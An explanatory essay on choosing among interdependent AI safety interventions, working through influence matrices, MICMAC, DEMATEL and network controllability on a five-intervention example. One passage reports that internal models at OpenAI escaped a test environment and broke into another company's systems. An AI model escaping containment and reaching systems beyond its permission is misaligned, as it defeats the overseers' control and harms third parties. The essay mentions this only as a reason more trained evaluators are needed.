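# Finding leverage points among interdependent AI safety interventions

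## What leverage means when safety interventions depend on one another

In AI safety, an intervention is any deliberate effort to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence, such as running a research programme, training researchers, testing AI models for dangerous abilities, drafting laws, or designing ways for one country to check what another is building. Foundations, governments and AI companies pay for much of this work, and each has to decide where its next grant or hire should go.

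The value of a grant for one safety intervention depends on what others have already funded. A law that requires companies to publish safety tests is worth little while nobody can run good tests, and a larger supply of testers is worth more once a law gives companies a reason to hire them. A funder therefore can't just estimate the benefit of each intervention separately, divide by its cost and work down the list. Two families of methods might help, both of which start from a diagram of how factors affect one another. Influence-dependence analysis adds up the effects that each factor has on the others, and network controllability is used to find where someone would have to act to steer the whole network.

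### Influence maps and their matrices

An influence map is a set of factors joined by arrows, where an arrow from A to B means that a change in A directly changes B. The same information fits into a square table called an influence matrix. *A Formal Method for the Construction of Cross Impact Matrices* (Hilborn, 1974) described this layout for resource scientists, with every important variable appearing once as a row and once as a column. By the usual convention, the number in row A and column B shows how strongly A affects B.

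The numbers are usually coarse. *Influence Matrix*, a methods guide from the University of Sussex, gives the 0-to-3 scale that the biochemist Frederic Vester used. A 0 means even a strong change in A hardly affects B, a 2 means B changes in proportion to A, and a 3 means a weak change in A produces a strong change in B. A factor's row sum is its influence score, and its column sum is its dependence score.

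A matrix of n factors has n² − n cells to fill, since no factor gets a score for acting on itself. Five factors therefore require 20 judgements, ten require 90 and forty require 1,560. Gordon warned in *Cross-Impact Method* (1994) that judges may well fall asleep during the scoring. The University of Sussex guide cites a matrix of 28 factors that took three to three and a half hours to score, or roughly fifteen seconds for each of its 756 cells.

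### An example with five interventions

A small map makes the later arguments easier to follow. It is an invention for illustration: no panel of experts scored it, and while published work gives good grounds for believing that each arrow exists, it says much less about how strong the arrows are. The five interventions are:

- researcher training (T);
- model evaluations (E), which are tests of what an AI model can do and how it behaves;
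- a disclosure law (D), which obliges developers to publish safety information;
- release conditions (R), the requirements that a model must meet before its developer lets people use it;
- international verification (V), by which states check one another's compliance with an agreement on AI.

**T to E.** Evaluations need people who can run them. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) say that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of the companies being tested, and they urge policymakers to invest in training and certification. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise finds only a few specialised private evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, and a few government agencies. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), even fewer people can evaluate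 AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

A 2026 investigation illustrates the shortage of trained people. That summer, staff from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. More trained people would presumably have helped, but so would better agents, which is a reason to suspect that the dependence on trained people will weaken with time.

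**E to D.** California's SB 53, a 2025 disclosure law, requires developers with annual revenues above $500 million to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and whether outside evaluators took part, according to the law firm ZwillGen. If the assessments are poor, the public gets poor disclosures. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, treats the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy and concludes that California will need a stronger evaluation ecosystem alongside it.

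**E to R.** Companies' safety frameworks typically assess a model's dangerous capabilities and then the safeguards against them, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body. Both stages are evaluations, so a release condition can be no better than the test it relies on. Regulators use the same tests. Charnock and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators examine their models.

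**E to V.** A state that takes precautions alone will weaken its own industry and may still face the same hazards from other states' AI systems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives this as a motive for common rules that states can check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines three goals for such checks: finding computing power, confirming that nobody is using a known stock of it for a large training run, and confirming that a reported model evaluation is authentic. The third is useful only if the evaluation was informative.

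If each arrow counts as 1, the matrix looks like this:

| Row acts on column | T | E | D | R | V | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher training (T) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model evaluations (E) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Disclosure law (D) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release conditions (R) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| International verification (V) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
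| Dependence score | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

There is a good case for a fifth arrow, from D back to E, because laws can create demand for evaluations, though how much depends on how they are drafted. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, which gives evaluators paying customers. California's SB 813, of September 2026, creates an official designation for evaluators but, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, does not require any developer to hire one. Someone scoring the matrix might reasonably enter a 3 for the Illinois law and a 1 for the California one. The arrow also creates a loop, because evaluations improve disclosure and disclosure rules lead to more evaluations. Loops complicate the counting, so the four-arrow version comes first.

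### Interventions and conditions

All five items on this map are things that somebody can fund or carry out. Most published maps contain conditions, such as public trust, competition between companies, and the supply of skilled evaluators. A funder can't pay for a condition directly, only for an intervention that might change it, and a condition may be at the centre of a map even though nobody knows how to change it.

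Several interventions can also produce the same condition at very different costs. For example, a fellowship, a professional certificate or higher government salaries might increase the supply of competent evaluators. A map with a single box for "evaluator supply" doesn't help anyone choose among them.

The method Gordon describes separates events from policies. The matrix holds events and their probabilities, and a policy is a change the analyst makes to the matrix, either by altering an event's probability or by adding a new event. The analyst then reruns the calculation and compares the results. On that view, an arrow such as T to E is shorthand for saying that the training scheme raises the number of competent evaluators, and that this number limits how many evaluations get done.

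### Three different questions

People use the word "leverage" for at least three things, and the five-intervention map gives a different answer for each.

One kind of leverage is downstream influence, the total effect of a factor on all the others, both directly and through chains of arrows. Evaluations have three outgoing arrows and training has only one, so evaluations rank higher if we count only direct effects. But training's one arrow leads to evaluations, so it reaches four factors in total, while evaluations reach three. Training therefore ranks higher if effects pass down the chain at full strength, but evaluations may rank higher if effects weaken along the way. MICMAC and DEMATEL are two established ranking methods that calculate this kind of influence.

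Leverage can also mean the power to steer the whole system, bringing every factor to any chosen level. Someone who controls only training can't do this. In a simple linear model, more training raises evaluations, which raise disclosure, release conditions and verification together in fixed proportions, so training can't tighten release conditions without also changing verification. Setting all five factors separately requires direct control of training and of two of the other three factors that evaluations affect. Network theorists call the factors that need direct control driver nodes. Evaluations have the most connections but don't need direct control, because training already moves them. Release conditions and verification may each need it, even though they affect nothing else. The list of driver nodes is therefore not a ranking of importance.

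Leverage can also mean risk reduced per dollar. Suppose good evaluations already exist, but no rule stops a company from releasing a model that fails them. A million dollars spent on release conditions (R) could then reduce risk far more than a million spent on training, even though R has an influence score of zero. The map would not show this, because it includes no costs and no arrows from interventions to risk.

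A funder needs an answer to this last question, and the word "leverage" is best reserved for its subject, the improvement in a chosen outcome from one more unit of effort on an intervention. Downstream influence may be evidence of leverage, and a training scheme that feeds four other programmes probably deserves a closer look. But deciding whether that scheme is worth the next dollar requires information that neither the arrows nor the scores supply.

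### Meadows and the wrong direction

The American environmental scientist Donella Meadows did much to popularize the idea of a leverage point. Her 1999 essay *Leverage Points* ranks twelve places to intervene in a system. Numbers such as taxes and standards are at the bottom, information flows and rules are around the middle, and the goals of the system and the outlook behind them are near the top. By this ranking, a disclosure law, which changes who knows what, would probably outrank a bigger training budget, which changes a number. She offered the order as tentative and based it on her experience with systems models, not on a formula. She also passed on a warning from Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics, that people often know where a leverage point is but push it in the wrong direction. His example was economic growth. In his model of the world economy, growth was a leverage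 point, as political leaders believed, but they were pushing for more of it when the model called for less.

An influence score doesn't prevent this error, because a scale from 0 to 3 has no negative values. A disclosure law might lead companies to look less hard for problems they would have to publish. That would be a strong effect of D on E, and it would be scored 3, the same as the effect of a law that doubled the number of tests.

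### Where influence matrices come from

The early versions did have signs to show whether one event made another more or less likely. Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised the cross-impact method in 1966 to find out whether forecasts could rest on judgements about how future events interact. They first used it in a game called *Future*, which the company Kaiser Aluminum gave away as a promotional gift. Each card described an event and its probability, and a twenty-sided die decided whether the event happened. If it did, the player turned the card over to see its effects on other cards, such as making event 12 10 percent likelier and event 53 15 percent less likely. Players could also invest in an event to make it likelier. Sometimes the best move was to invest in a secondary event that would favour the one they wanted. People who fund training for the sake of everything downstream hope for more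 or less the same effect. In 1968 Gordon and his colleague Hayward put the method on a computer at UCLA, using impacts from −10 to +10 and many repeated plays to estimate the final probabilities.

The answers were changes in the probability of a named event. In one of Gordon's worked examples, on the chemical industry, the experts give a 20 percent chance that returns on conventional research will decline. If computers are certain to take over much of chemical research, that chance falls to 13 percent. If government is certain to intervene more in innovation, it rises to 29 percent. This is close to what a funder wants to know, and the main thing missing is how much it would cost to bring about each event.

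According to the University of Sussex guide, Vester and the French forecaster Michel Godet later simplified the approach. *Structural Analysis*, a handbook chapter on the French school's methods, classifies the simpler matrices separately from the probabilistic ones. The simpler matrices spare experts from estimating probabilities and let them put factors that are hard to measure, such as trust, in the same table as measurable ones. But they no longer include a named event, so a row sum gives a factor's influence on the system in general, while a funder usually cares about one particular outcome.

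As Gordon pointed out, both versions record only effects between pairs, while the important interactions may involve three or more things. The investigation at OpenAI was probably such a case. The evaluators were short-staffed and, according to Charnock and colleagues, also could not query the model involved. Adding only staff or only access would have achieved little. A matrix has a cell for training's effect on evaluations and could have one for the effect of access, but it has no cell for their combined effect.

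## Ranking by direct and indirect influence

A row sum counts only direct effects, so it misses any effect that researcher training (T) has through evaluations (E). MICMAC also counts indirect effects. Godet and Duperrin proposed it in 1974 during a study of nuclear energy in France, and its name abbreviates a French phrase meaning roughly "cross-impact matrix, multiplication applied to a classification".

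### From a list of factors to a chart

The handbook chapter *Structural Analysis*, by Arcade, Godet and colleagues, explains how a group should carry out the method. A team of no more than 12 people first lists the factors, using interviews and brainstorming, and writes a glossary so that everyone means the same thing by each name. The list should normally have no more than 80 factors. The team then goes through the matrix row by row, asking whether each factor acts directly on each of the others, and scores any effect 1 (weak), 2 (average) or 3 (strong). With 70 factors, this means answering nearly 5,000 questions in a seminar of two to three days.

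The group should score only direct effects. For example, it should not draw an arrow from training to international verification (V), because training acts on verification through evaluations and the method will count that route later. Arcade and colleagues also warn against drawing an arrow between two factors that move together only because a third drives both. If two factors seem to affect each other, Arcade and colleagues advise choosing the more direct of the two arrows where possible. In their experience, a satisfactory matrix has about 20 percent of its cells filled. The four-arrow map has 4 of 20 filled, which matches that figure.

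Settanni, Heijungs and Srai (2022), in *Where have all the equations gone?*, point out that scores like these rank effects by strength but don't show how much stronger one effect is than another. A group could therefore replace 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 3 and 9 without contradicting any of its judgements. But this could change the ranking of factors, because a factor with two average effects ranks above a factor with one strong effect on the first scale (4 to 3) and below it on the second (6 to 9).

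Once the matrix is full, the group adds up the rows and columns and plots each factor on a chart, with influence on the vertical axis and dependence on the horizontal. Lines through the two averages divide the chart into four classes. This is how the four-arrow map comes out on direct effects alone:

| Class | Influence | Dependence | How the handbook interprets it | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
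| Determinant | High | Low | Conditions most of the system | T |
| Relay | High | High | Unstable, since action on it spreads and may rebound | E |
| Dependent | Low | High | Shows the results of changes elsewhere | D, R, V |
| Autonomous | Low | Low | Mostly outside the system's dynamics | None |

Arcade and colleagues say that determinant factors are most often features of the environment, which people inside the system generally can't control and which tend to act as a source of inertia, so calling a factor determinant isn't enough reason to fund work on it. In AI safety, competition between states would probably be one of these factors. The chart also roughly indicates how predictable the system is. If the points lie along the two axes in an L shape, changing the determinant factors should have fairly predictable results, whereas points spread along the diagonal suggest a lot of feedback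 in the system.

### Why multiplying a matrix counts paths

So far the method has used only direct effects. MICMAC includes indirect ones by multiplying the influence matrix, M, by itself. For each factor that could stand between training (T) and verification (V), it multiplies the score from T to that factor by the score from that factor to V. The sum of these products is the entry of M² in row T and column V. If all the scores are 0 or 1, a product equals 1 only when both arrows exist. Evaluations are the only factor with both, so the entry is 1, which means there is one two-arrow path from training to verification.

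Each further multiplication by M extends every path by one arrow, so an entry of M³ counts the paths of exactly three arrows, an entry of M⁴ counts those of four, and so on. These paths may loop and pass through the same factor several times. For matrices with larger scores, each path adds the product of its scores to the entry, as Díaz (2009) proves in *Indirect Influences*.

That product causes a problem with the 0-to-3 scale. Two strong arrows in a row contribute 3 × 3 = 9, three times as much as one strong arrow, and four in a row contribute 81. The effect grows as it passes from one intervention to the next, though most people would expect it to weaken. Using only zeros and ones avoids the problem but treats weak and strong effects alike. According to Settanni and colleagues, accounts of MICMAC do not always specify which kind of matrix the analyst should multiply.

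Arcade and colleagues say that the ranking generally becomes stable once the count includes paths of four or five arrows, so their software never goes beyond the ninth power. They also say that about 80 percent of the results only confirm what members of the group already thought.

Arcade and colleagues take the 80 percent as validating the method to some extent. This seems weak evidence, because the same people supplied the intuitions and the scores, and the two would mostly agree even if the group were wrong about the arrows. They see the remaining 20 percent, the surprises, as the major added value of the exercise, and they tell the group to question those results closely. A surprise might be a real insight about a neglected factor, or it might come from the arithmetic.

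### The five interventions, with and without feedback

On the four-arrow map, squaring the matrix adds three indirect paths for training and none for evaluations, whose arrows all lead to items with no outgoing arrows. Training therefore trails evaluations 1 to 3 on direct influence but leads 4 to 3 when all paths are counted. Arcade and colleagues hope for this kind of surprise, and the result makes some sense because everything else on the map depends on having trained people.

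Training's lead disappears if effects weaken enough along the way. Suppose that only a share r of an effect, called the retention, survives each further arrow. Training's total becomes 1 + 3r, while evaluations stay at 3, so training leads only if r is greater than two thirds. We would need empirical evidence to know whether that much of training's benefit carries through evaluations to the laws and agreements beyond them, because the matrix contains no information about this.

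Evaluations also change class. In the direct chart they are a relay, because their dependence score of 1 is above the average of 0.8. Adding the two-arrow paths raises the dependence of the three interventions downstream, which lifts the average to 1.4 and makes evaluations a determinant, even though no arrow into or out of them has changed. A group would therefore treat evaluations as unstable if it read the direct chart and as a foundation if it read the indirect one.

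The third power of this matrix is zero because the map has no path of three arrows. The simplest form of MICMAC raises the matrix to a single high power and ranks factors by the row sums of the result. Díaz describes the method this way, with a power of 4 or 5, and notes that it finds no influence in a short chain. On the four-arrow map, it would give all five factors a score of zero.

Adding the arrow from the disclosure law (D) back to evaluations gets rid of the zeros, but the ranking then never settles:

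| Length of path | T | E | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 arrow | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 arrows | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 arrows | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 arrows | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 arrows | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Release conditions (R) and verification score zero throughout. An analyst who stopped at the fourth power would recommend training and the disclosure law, while one who stopped at the fifth would recommend evaluations. Calculating higher powers doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the pattern repeats forever.

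This happens because two of the three links out of evaluations on the map lead to dead ends, so a path can use them only as its last step. A path that starts at evaluations is there before its last step, with all three options, whenever its length is odd. Paths that start at training or the disclosure law reach evaluations one step later, so they have the three options when their length is even.

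According to QuantEcon's *The Perron-Frobenius Theorem*, the largest eigenvalue of a matrix controls how its high powers behave. An eigenvalue is a number by which the matrix stretches a particular combination of the factors. If one eigenvalue is larger in absolute value than all the others, its combination eventually outweighs the rest and the ranking normally settles. The feedback map has two eigenvalues of equal absolute value, 1 and −1, and the contribution of the −1 changes sign at every multiplication.

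### Different calculations under one name

Arcade and colleagues seem to intend a different calculation in the handbook. They describe a final matrix that counts all paths up to a given length, not just those of exactly that length. On the feedback map, this gives a more stable ranking, with evaluations always ahead or level. Evaluations lead by 3 to 1 for paths of up to one arrow, and all three interventions have 4 for up to two arrows. Evaluations lead by 7 to 5 for up to three arrows, and all three have 8 for up to four. The lead of two matters less as the totals grow.

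A third version is also common. *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods* (2026) defines MICMAC as an analysis of a reachability matrix, which records only whether one factor can reach another by any route. This practice comes from interpretive structural modelling, a technique that the systems scientist John Warfield developed in the 1970s to arrange factors in levels. Settanni and colleagues complain that users of the technique now apply the name MICMAC to the four-class chart alone. By the usual convention, each factor also reaches itself, so training ranks first on the feedback map because it reaches five factors, while evaluations and the disclosure law reach four each.

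A reader told that "MICMAC ranked training first" therefore needs to know which calculation the analyst used. With the same five arrows, a fixed power can rank either training or evaluations first, a cumulative count ranks evaluations first or gives a tie, and reachability ranks training first.

### DEMATEL and the price of a settled answer

DEMATEL, short for Decision Making Trial and Evaluation Laboratory, is another method from the 1970s. It avoids both the zeros and the alternation by scaling the matrix down before adding up all its powers. As Settanni and colleagues set it out, the analyst finds the largest row sum in M and divides every score by it, which gives a scaled matrix A. The total influence matrix is then

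T* = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the exponent −1 means matrix inversion. (T* is a matrix and has nothing to do with the T for training.) Economists use the same formula to trace how demand for one industry's products spreads through the industries that supply it, and DEMATEL's founders knew that work.

The largest row sum on the feedback map is 3, for evaluations, so successive terms are divided by rising powers of 3. The total for evaluations is 3/3 + 1/9 + 3/27 + 1/81 + ... = 1.25. For training and the disclosure law, the total is 1/3 + 3/9 + 1/27 + 3/81 + ... = 0.75 each. The terms shrink quickly enough for the sums to converge, and evaluations rank first by a clear margin.

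Settanni and colleagues observe that people who apply DEMATEL seldom explain that the purpose of the scaling is to make the series converge. Scaling doesn't always make it converge. If two factors affect only each other, with a score of 1 in each direction, the largest row sum is 1. Dividing by it changes nothing, so the total grows without limit.

The more serious problem is that the scaling assumes a particular rate at which indirect influence weakens. Dividing every score by 3 before taking powers gives the same ranking as leaving the scores alone and setting retention to one third. Nobody estimated that one third. It comes from evaluations happening to have three outgoing arrows. DEMATEL's founders described the scaling as the decreasing importance of indirect influence. It is reasonable to believe that indirect influence weakens, but that doesn't establish how fast.

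This matters on the four-arrow map, where training needs a retention above two thirds to rank first. DEMATEL gives evaluations a score of 1 and training 0.67. Because evaluations have three outgoing arrows, the scaling divides by three, so each of training's three indirect effects counts for a third of a direct one, and together they equal one direct effect. If evaluations fed ten other interventions, each of training's ten indirect effects would count for a tenth, and the total would still equal one direct effect. On a map of this shape, training can therefore never rank first once evaluations have two or more outgoing arrows, however much of its effect is passed on in reality.

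Changes elsewhere on the map can also alter retention along a chain. Adding a government safety institute with an arrow to each of the other five interventions would raise the largest row sum to 5 and reduce retention to one fifth everywhere, including on the path from training through evaluations to verification. A single rate for the whole map is also doubtful, because the effect of better evaluations probably carries further through a law that requires audits than through one that only encourages them.

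DEMATEL also produces more than one ranking. Its usual chart plots each factor's net position, which is influence minus dependence, against the sum of the two. On the feedback map, evaluations have a total dependence of 0.875, which gives them a net position of 0.375 and a sum of 2.125. Training depends on nothing, so its net position and sum are both 0.75. Training therefore ranks first by net position but well behind evaluations by sum, and a funder could use the same output to justify prioritizing either one.

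Díaz's PWP method uses a different form of damping. It divides the contribution of paths of length k by k factorial, so paths of two arrows count for a half, paths of three for a sixth and paths of four for a twenty-fourth. Factorials grow so fast that the sum converges for any matrix, including one with negative scores, without scaling. The analyst must still choose how much influence is retained at each arrow, but does so at least explicitly, by setting a parameter, λ, that multiplies a path's contribution once for each arrow. On the four-arrow map, evaluations lead if λ is 1, and training leads if λ is above four thirds.

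An analyst with no evidence about retention could report the level of retention at which the order changes, for example that training comes first if more than two thirds of its effect survives each further step. This result is more useful than either ranking because someone who knows evaluation work can argue with it.

### When a stable order exists

The alternation on the feedback map can also occur on larger maps. Settanni and colleagues find that the MICMAC literature assumes without proof that the rankings stop changing beyond some power of the matrix. They also point out that DEMATEL requires the powers of its scaled matrix to approach zero, whereas MICMAC can't produce a ranking if the powers of its matrix become zero. Few studies that use MICMAC check for either problem.

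In *Stability of cross impact matrices*, Jodlbauer, Tripathi and colleagues (2022) examined when a stable order exists. They found that some maps have none, and that maps with more direct links are less likely to be unstable. A stable order can differ significantly from the direct ranking. They concluded that without a stable order, nobody can categorise the factors, and the system is therefore uncontrollable. Calling the system uncontrollable goes too far. The powers of the feedback map alternate forever, but a funder who pays for good training would presumably still get better evaluations.

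In a companion paper, *Analyzing Cross-impact Matrices for Managerial Decision-making Problems with the DEMATEL Approach*, the same four researchers (Tripathi, Bachmann and colleagues) tested how much difference indirect effects make in larger maps. They generated about 600,000 random matrices of 20 to 100 factors, filled between 5 and 100 percent of the cells with scores of 1, 2 or 3, and gave every factor at least one arrow in and one arrow out. For each matrix, they compared the direct ranking with the DEMATEL ranking, using both the ratio of influence to dependence and the product of the two.

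The direct and total rankings differed most in sparse matrices. Their rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, reached about 0.99 in a matrix with 228 filled cells but was only 0.62 to 0.66 in matrices with 32 or 34. Tripathi and colleagues also counted the factors that switched from mainly influencing others to mainly depending on them, or the reverse. When 5 to 25 percent of the cells were filled, more than half of the matrices had at least one such factor. That range includes the 20 percent that Arcade and colleagues recommend.

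The shifts were usually small. With the strictest dividing line between the two roles, fewer than 1 percent of all the matrices had more than a tenth of their factors switch, and with a wide neutral zone in the middle, almost none did. Most factors in a typical map would therefore keep their role, and the switches would mainly affect the few near the boundary. But for a funder with a short list, a switch by one factor could decide the grant. Random matrices also show only how often the two rankings disagree, not which is closer to the truth.

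Different indirect methods also produce different rankings. In *Analytical comparison of cross impact steady state, DEMATEL, and page rank*, Jodlbauer and Tripathi (2023) compared the stable order from repeated multiplication with the rankings from DEMATEL and PageRank, the method Google introduced to order search results. They report that the three rankings differ notably because each method rests on different assumptions.

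### Adding links until the order settles

Jodlbauer and colleagues advise managers whose map lacks a stable order to assume the map is incomplete and add links, ideally until the order is stable. Sometimes this must be right, since groups do forget links, and an unstable ranking is a reasonable prompt to look for them. But instability doesn't show which link is missing, and several candidates may be equally plausible.

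The feedback map shows how much can depend on the choice. Each row below adds a single arrow to it, and each arrow has a decent argument behind it:

| New arrow | Argument for it | First place |
|---|---|---|
| V to D | An international agreement may oblige states to pass disclosure laws | E, from the third power onwards |
| D to T | Disclosure rules create demand for evaluators, and so for training | D, from the second power onwards |
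| T to D | Trained staff help agencies to write and enforce the law | T, from the second power onwards |

With the last of these arrows, training stays first, though evaluations and the disclosure law still swap places below it. A group could therefore keep any of the three interventions in first place by choosing which arrow to include. With all three arrows, training and the disclosure law tie for first from the second power on, and evaluations, which lead on direct influence, fall behind both.

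Tripathi and colleagues warn that the total ranking may be useless if people add links arbitrarily or enter an indirect effect as a direct one. The advice to add links is safe only if the evidence would have led the group to add them without having seen the ranking. One way to ensure this could be to settle the links before anyone runs the calculation.

The advice is also in tension with the handbook, in which Arcade and colleagues want a sparse matrix and discourage arrows in both directions between the same two factors. If a group followed them and dropped either arrow between evaluations and the disclosure law, the loop would disappear and the third power would again be zero. The rule prevents double-counting, but it can also remove real feedback of the kind the Illinois audit requirement creates.

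Some methods add links automatically. PageRank, for example, combines the map with a second one in which every factor has a weak arrow to every factor, including itself. At the usual setting, the added arrows carry 14 percent of the weight. They guarantee a stable answer, but Díaz shows that when a map has only one arrow, from a first factor to a second, PageRank still makes the first depend somewhat on the second. This is harmless for web pages, since a reader might jump to any page at random. It is harder to defend for safety interventions, where it implies that release conditions in one country slightly increase the supply of trained researchers simply because both are on the list.

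Adding an arrow from each factor to itself would also stop the alternation. A textbook chapter, likewise called *The Perron-Frobenius Theorem*, shows that if every factor can reach every other, these arrows guarantee that some power of the matrix has no zeros, which rules out endless alternation. On the feedback map, only evaluations and the disclosure law can reach each other, but that is enough here to stop the alternation. The row sums become 4, 8, 16 and 32 for evaluations, and 2, 6, 14 and 30 for both training and the disclosure law, so evaluations stay first. An arrow from evaluations to themselves might be realistic, since this year's tests provide methods and experience for next year's. But MICMAC's rules leave the diagonal empty, and a group that filled it only to stop the alternation would have no evidence for how strong those arrows should be.

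### Arrows taken from data

Many of these difficulties arise because the scores don't measure anything specific. *Indirect Influences in International Trade* (Díaz and Gómez, 2014) avoided them by applying PWP to 2011 trade figures for 177 countries. It defined one country's direct influence on another as the first country's share of the second's trade. The United States accounted for 3.8 percent of Spain's trade, and Spain for 6.8 percent of Cuba's. Multiplying these shares gives about 0.26 percent for the path from the United States through Spain to Cuba, which is smaller than either link. With measured shares, effects weaken along a chain without any need to use the largest row sum, although Díaz and Gómez still had to choose λ, which they set to 1.

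The indirect ranking also makes economic sense. In a network of 35 countries in the Americas, Brazil has more direct influence than Canada or Mexico but less indirect influence. Díaz and Gómez attribute this to Brazil's relatively inward-looking economy and to Canada and Mexico's close ties with the United States.

Even so, the data did not determine what an arrow should mean. China accounted for 13.9 percent of US trade, and the United States for 12.3 percent of China's, so by that measure China had the greater influence. Díaz and Gómez then divided the same trade flows by each country's GDP plus imports, which reversed the order. China's influence on the United States came to 3.0 percent, and US influence on China to 4.9 percent.

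A map of AI safety interventions would need comparable figures, such as the share of an evaluation team's staff trained by a particular programme, or the share of its income from legally required audits. These would put the arrows from T to E and from D to E on a common scale, but they wouldn't measure how much the staff or the money improves the evaluations.

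## What the mathematics of network control does and does not rank

MICMAC and DEMATEL depend on the strengths of the links between factors, most of which nobody has measured. One branch of control theory needs only the pattern of arrows, which makes it attractive for a map like the one of five safety interventions. Its main output is a list of driver nodes, the factors that need direct control, and this list does not rank factors by importance.

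### Control in the strict sense

In their review *Control principles of complex systems*, Liu and Barabási (2016) call a system controllable if suitable inputs can drive it from any starting state to any other in finite time. A state consists of the level of every factor. Controlling the five interventions would mean being able to reach any combination of levels, even an odd one such as strict release conditions with hardly any evaluations behind them.

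Most results assume a linear model:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

Here x lists the levels of the N factors, and dx/dt is the speed at which each level changes. A contains the effects of the factors on one another, so an arrow from training to evaluations means that more training makes evaluations grow faster. This A is the influence matrix with its rows and columns swapped, not the scaled matrix from DEMATEL. The vector u lists the outside signals, such as the flow of grants to each programme, and B shows which factors each signal acts on directly.

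Rudolf Kalman's 1963 test for control checks whether the columns of the matrices B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aᴺ⁻¹B contain N independent directions of movement. As in MICMAC, each multiplication by A follows the arrows one step further. Suppose every arrow on the four-arrow map has strength 1 and the only signal goes to researcher training (T). Then B moves training, AB moves evaluations (E), and A²B moves the disclosure law (D), release conditions (R) and international verification (V) by equal amounts. All further products are zero, so there are only three of the five independent directions that control requires.

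Kalman's test requires the strength of every connection, and rounding errors make it unreliable for large networks. In 1974 C.-T. Lin introduced structural controllability, which requires only the pattern of connections. A pattern is structurally controllable if some choice of nonzero strengths makes the system controllable, and then almost every choice does. The exceptions require exact numerical relationships between strengths, which a tiny change would break.

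Lin proved that a network is structurally controllable unless it contains a dilation or a factor that no outside signal can reach along the arrows. A dilation is a group of factors with fewer direct causes than members, counting outside signals as causes. On the four-arrow map, the disclosure law, release conditions and verification form a dilation because evaluations are their only cause. The three therefore move together unless two of them receive their own signals.

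### Counting the drivers

Testing every combination of factors on a 40-factor map would take about a trillion tests. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, found a way to avoid the search, using a maximum matching, the largest set of arrows in which no two share a starting point or an end point. Every factor at which none of these arrows ends is a driver node and needs its own signal. The result is their minimum inputs theorem:

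N_D = max(N − |M*|, 1)

where N_D is the smallest possible number of drivers and |M*| is the number of arrows in a maximum matching. The 1 is there because even a network with no unmatched factors needs at least one signal.

A matching on the four-arrow map can include two arrows, the one from training to evaluations and one of the three out of evaluations, so control takes 5 − 2 = 3 drivers. Training is always a driver, since no arrow ends there. The other drivers are any two of the disclosure law, release conditions and verification, depending on which arrow out of evaluations the matching includes. *Diversity of structural controllability of complex networks with given degree sequence* (Ghasemi, Pósfai and D'Souza, 2019) gives a rule that confirms the number. A network needs at least as many drivers as it has factors with no outgoing arrows, and this map has three such factors.

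Evaluations, the hub of the map, are never a driver, because every maximum matching includes the arrow from training to them. *Controllability of complex networks* similarly reports that, in both model and real networks, drivers tend not to be the nodes with the most links.

*Control contribution identifies top driver nodes in complex networks* (Zhang, Garas and Schweitzer, 2019) gives the extreme case of a three-node network with one node isolated. The isolated node is always a driver because no other node can influence it, but controlling it affects only that node. By the same logic, a safety project unconnected to any other work would be on every list of drivers, whatever its leverage.

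If one grant to evaluations improves a law, a set of release conditions and an international agreement together, the dilation is a reason for a funder to make the grant. It is an obstacle only for someone who wants to improve one of the three without the others.

### Scores for individual nodes

Several measures try to get more than a list of drivers out of the theory, and they disagree about the five interventions:

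| Measure | T | E | D, R or V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role in the smallest driver sets | Critical | Redundant | Intermittent |
| Drivers required after its removal (3 before) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Control centrality | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Control contribution | 0.60 | 0 | 0.13 |

The first row uses a classification that Liu and Barabási describe. A node is critical if it belongs to every smallest set of drivers, intermittent if it belongs to some and redundant if it belongs to none. The second row removes one node at a time and counts the drivers again, a procedure that other researchers have applied to human proteins. Without evaluations, the map has no arrows left and all four remaining interventions need a signal, so evaluations are critical under this procedure. Release conditions are redundant because the map is easier to control without them. Evaluations are therefore redundant in the first row but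 critical in the second, even though both rows use the same theory.

Control centrality is the closest thing here to a ranking by downstream influence. It is the number of independent directions in which someone could move the system by acting on one node alone. Training scores 3, as in the Kalman calculation above. *Control Centrality and Hierarchical Structure in Complex Networks* (Liu, Slotine and Barabási, 2012) reports that a node's score in a network without loops depends only on its layer in the hierarchy. The score equals the number of factors on the longest chain that starts at the node.

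The measure therefore gives higher scores for longer chains of influence, but not for more branches. Even if evaluations fed thirty laws, evaluations would still score 2 and training would still score 3. In a chain of four committees, each advising only the next, the first would score 4. Feedback also changes the order. Including the arrow from the disclosure law back to evaluations raises the law's score from 1 to 3, level with training and ahead of evaluations.

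Zhang and colleagues propose a measure called control contribution. It multiplies the share of smallest driver sets that include a node by the largest share of the network that the node can control as a driver. Training is in every set and can control three of the five factors, so it scores 0.60. Release conditions are in two of the three sets and can control only themselves, so they score 2/3 × 1/5, or about 0.13. Evaluations score zero because they are never a driver.

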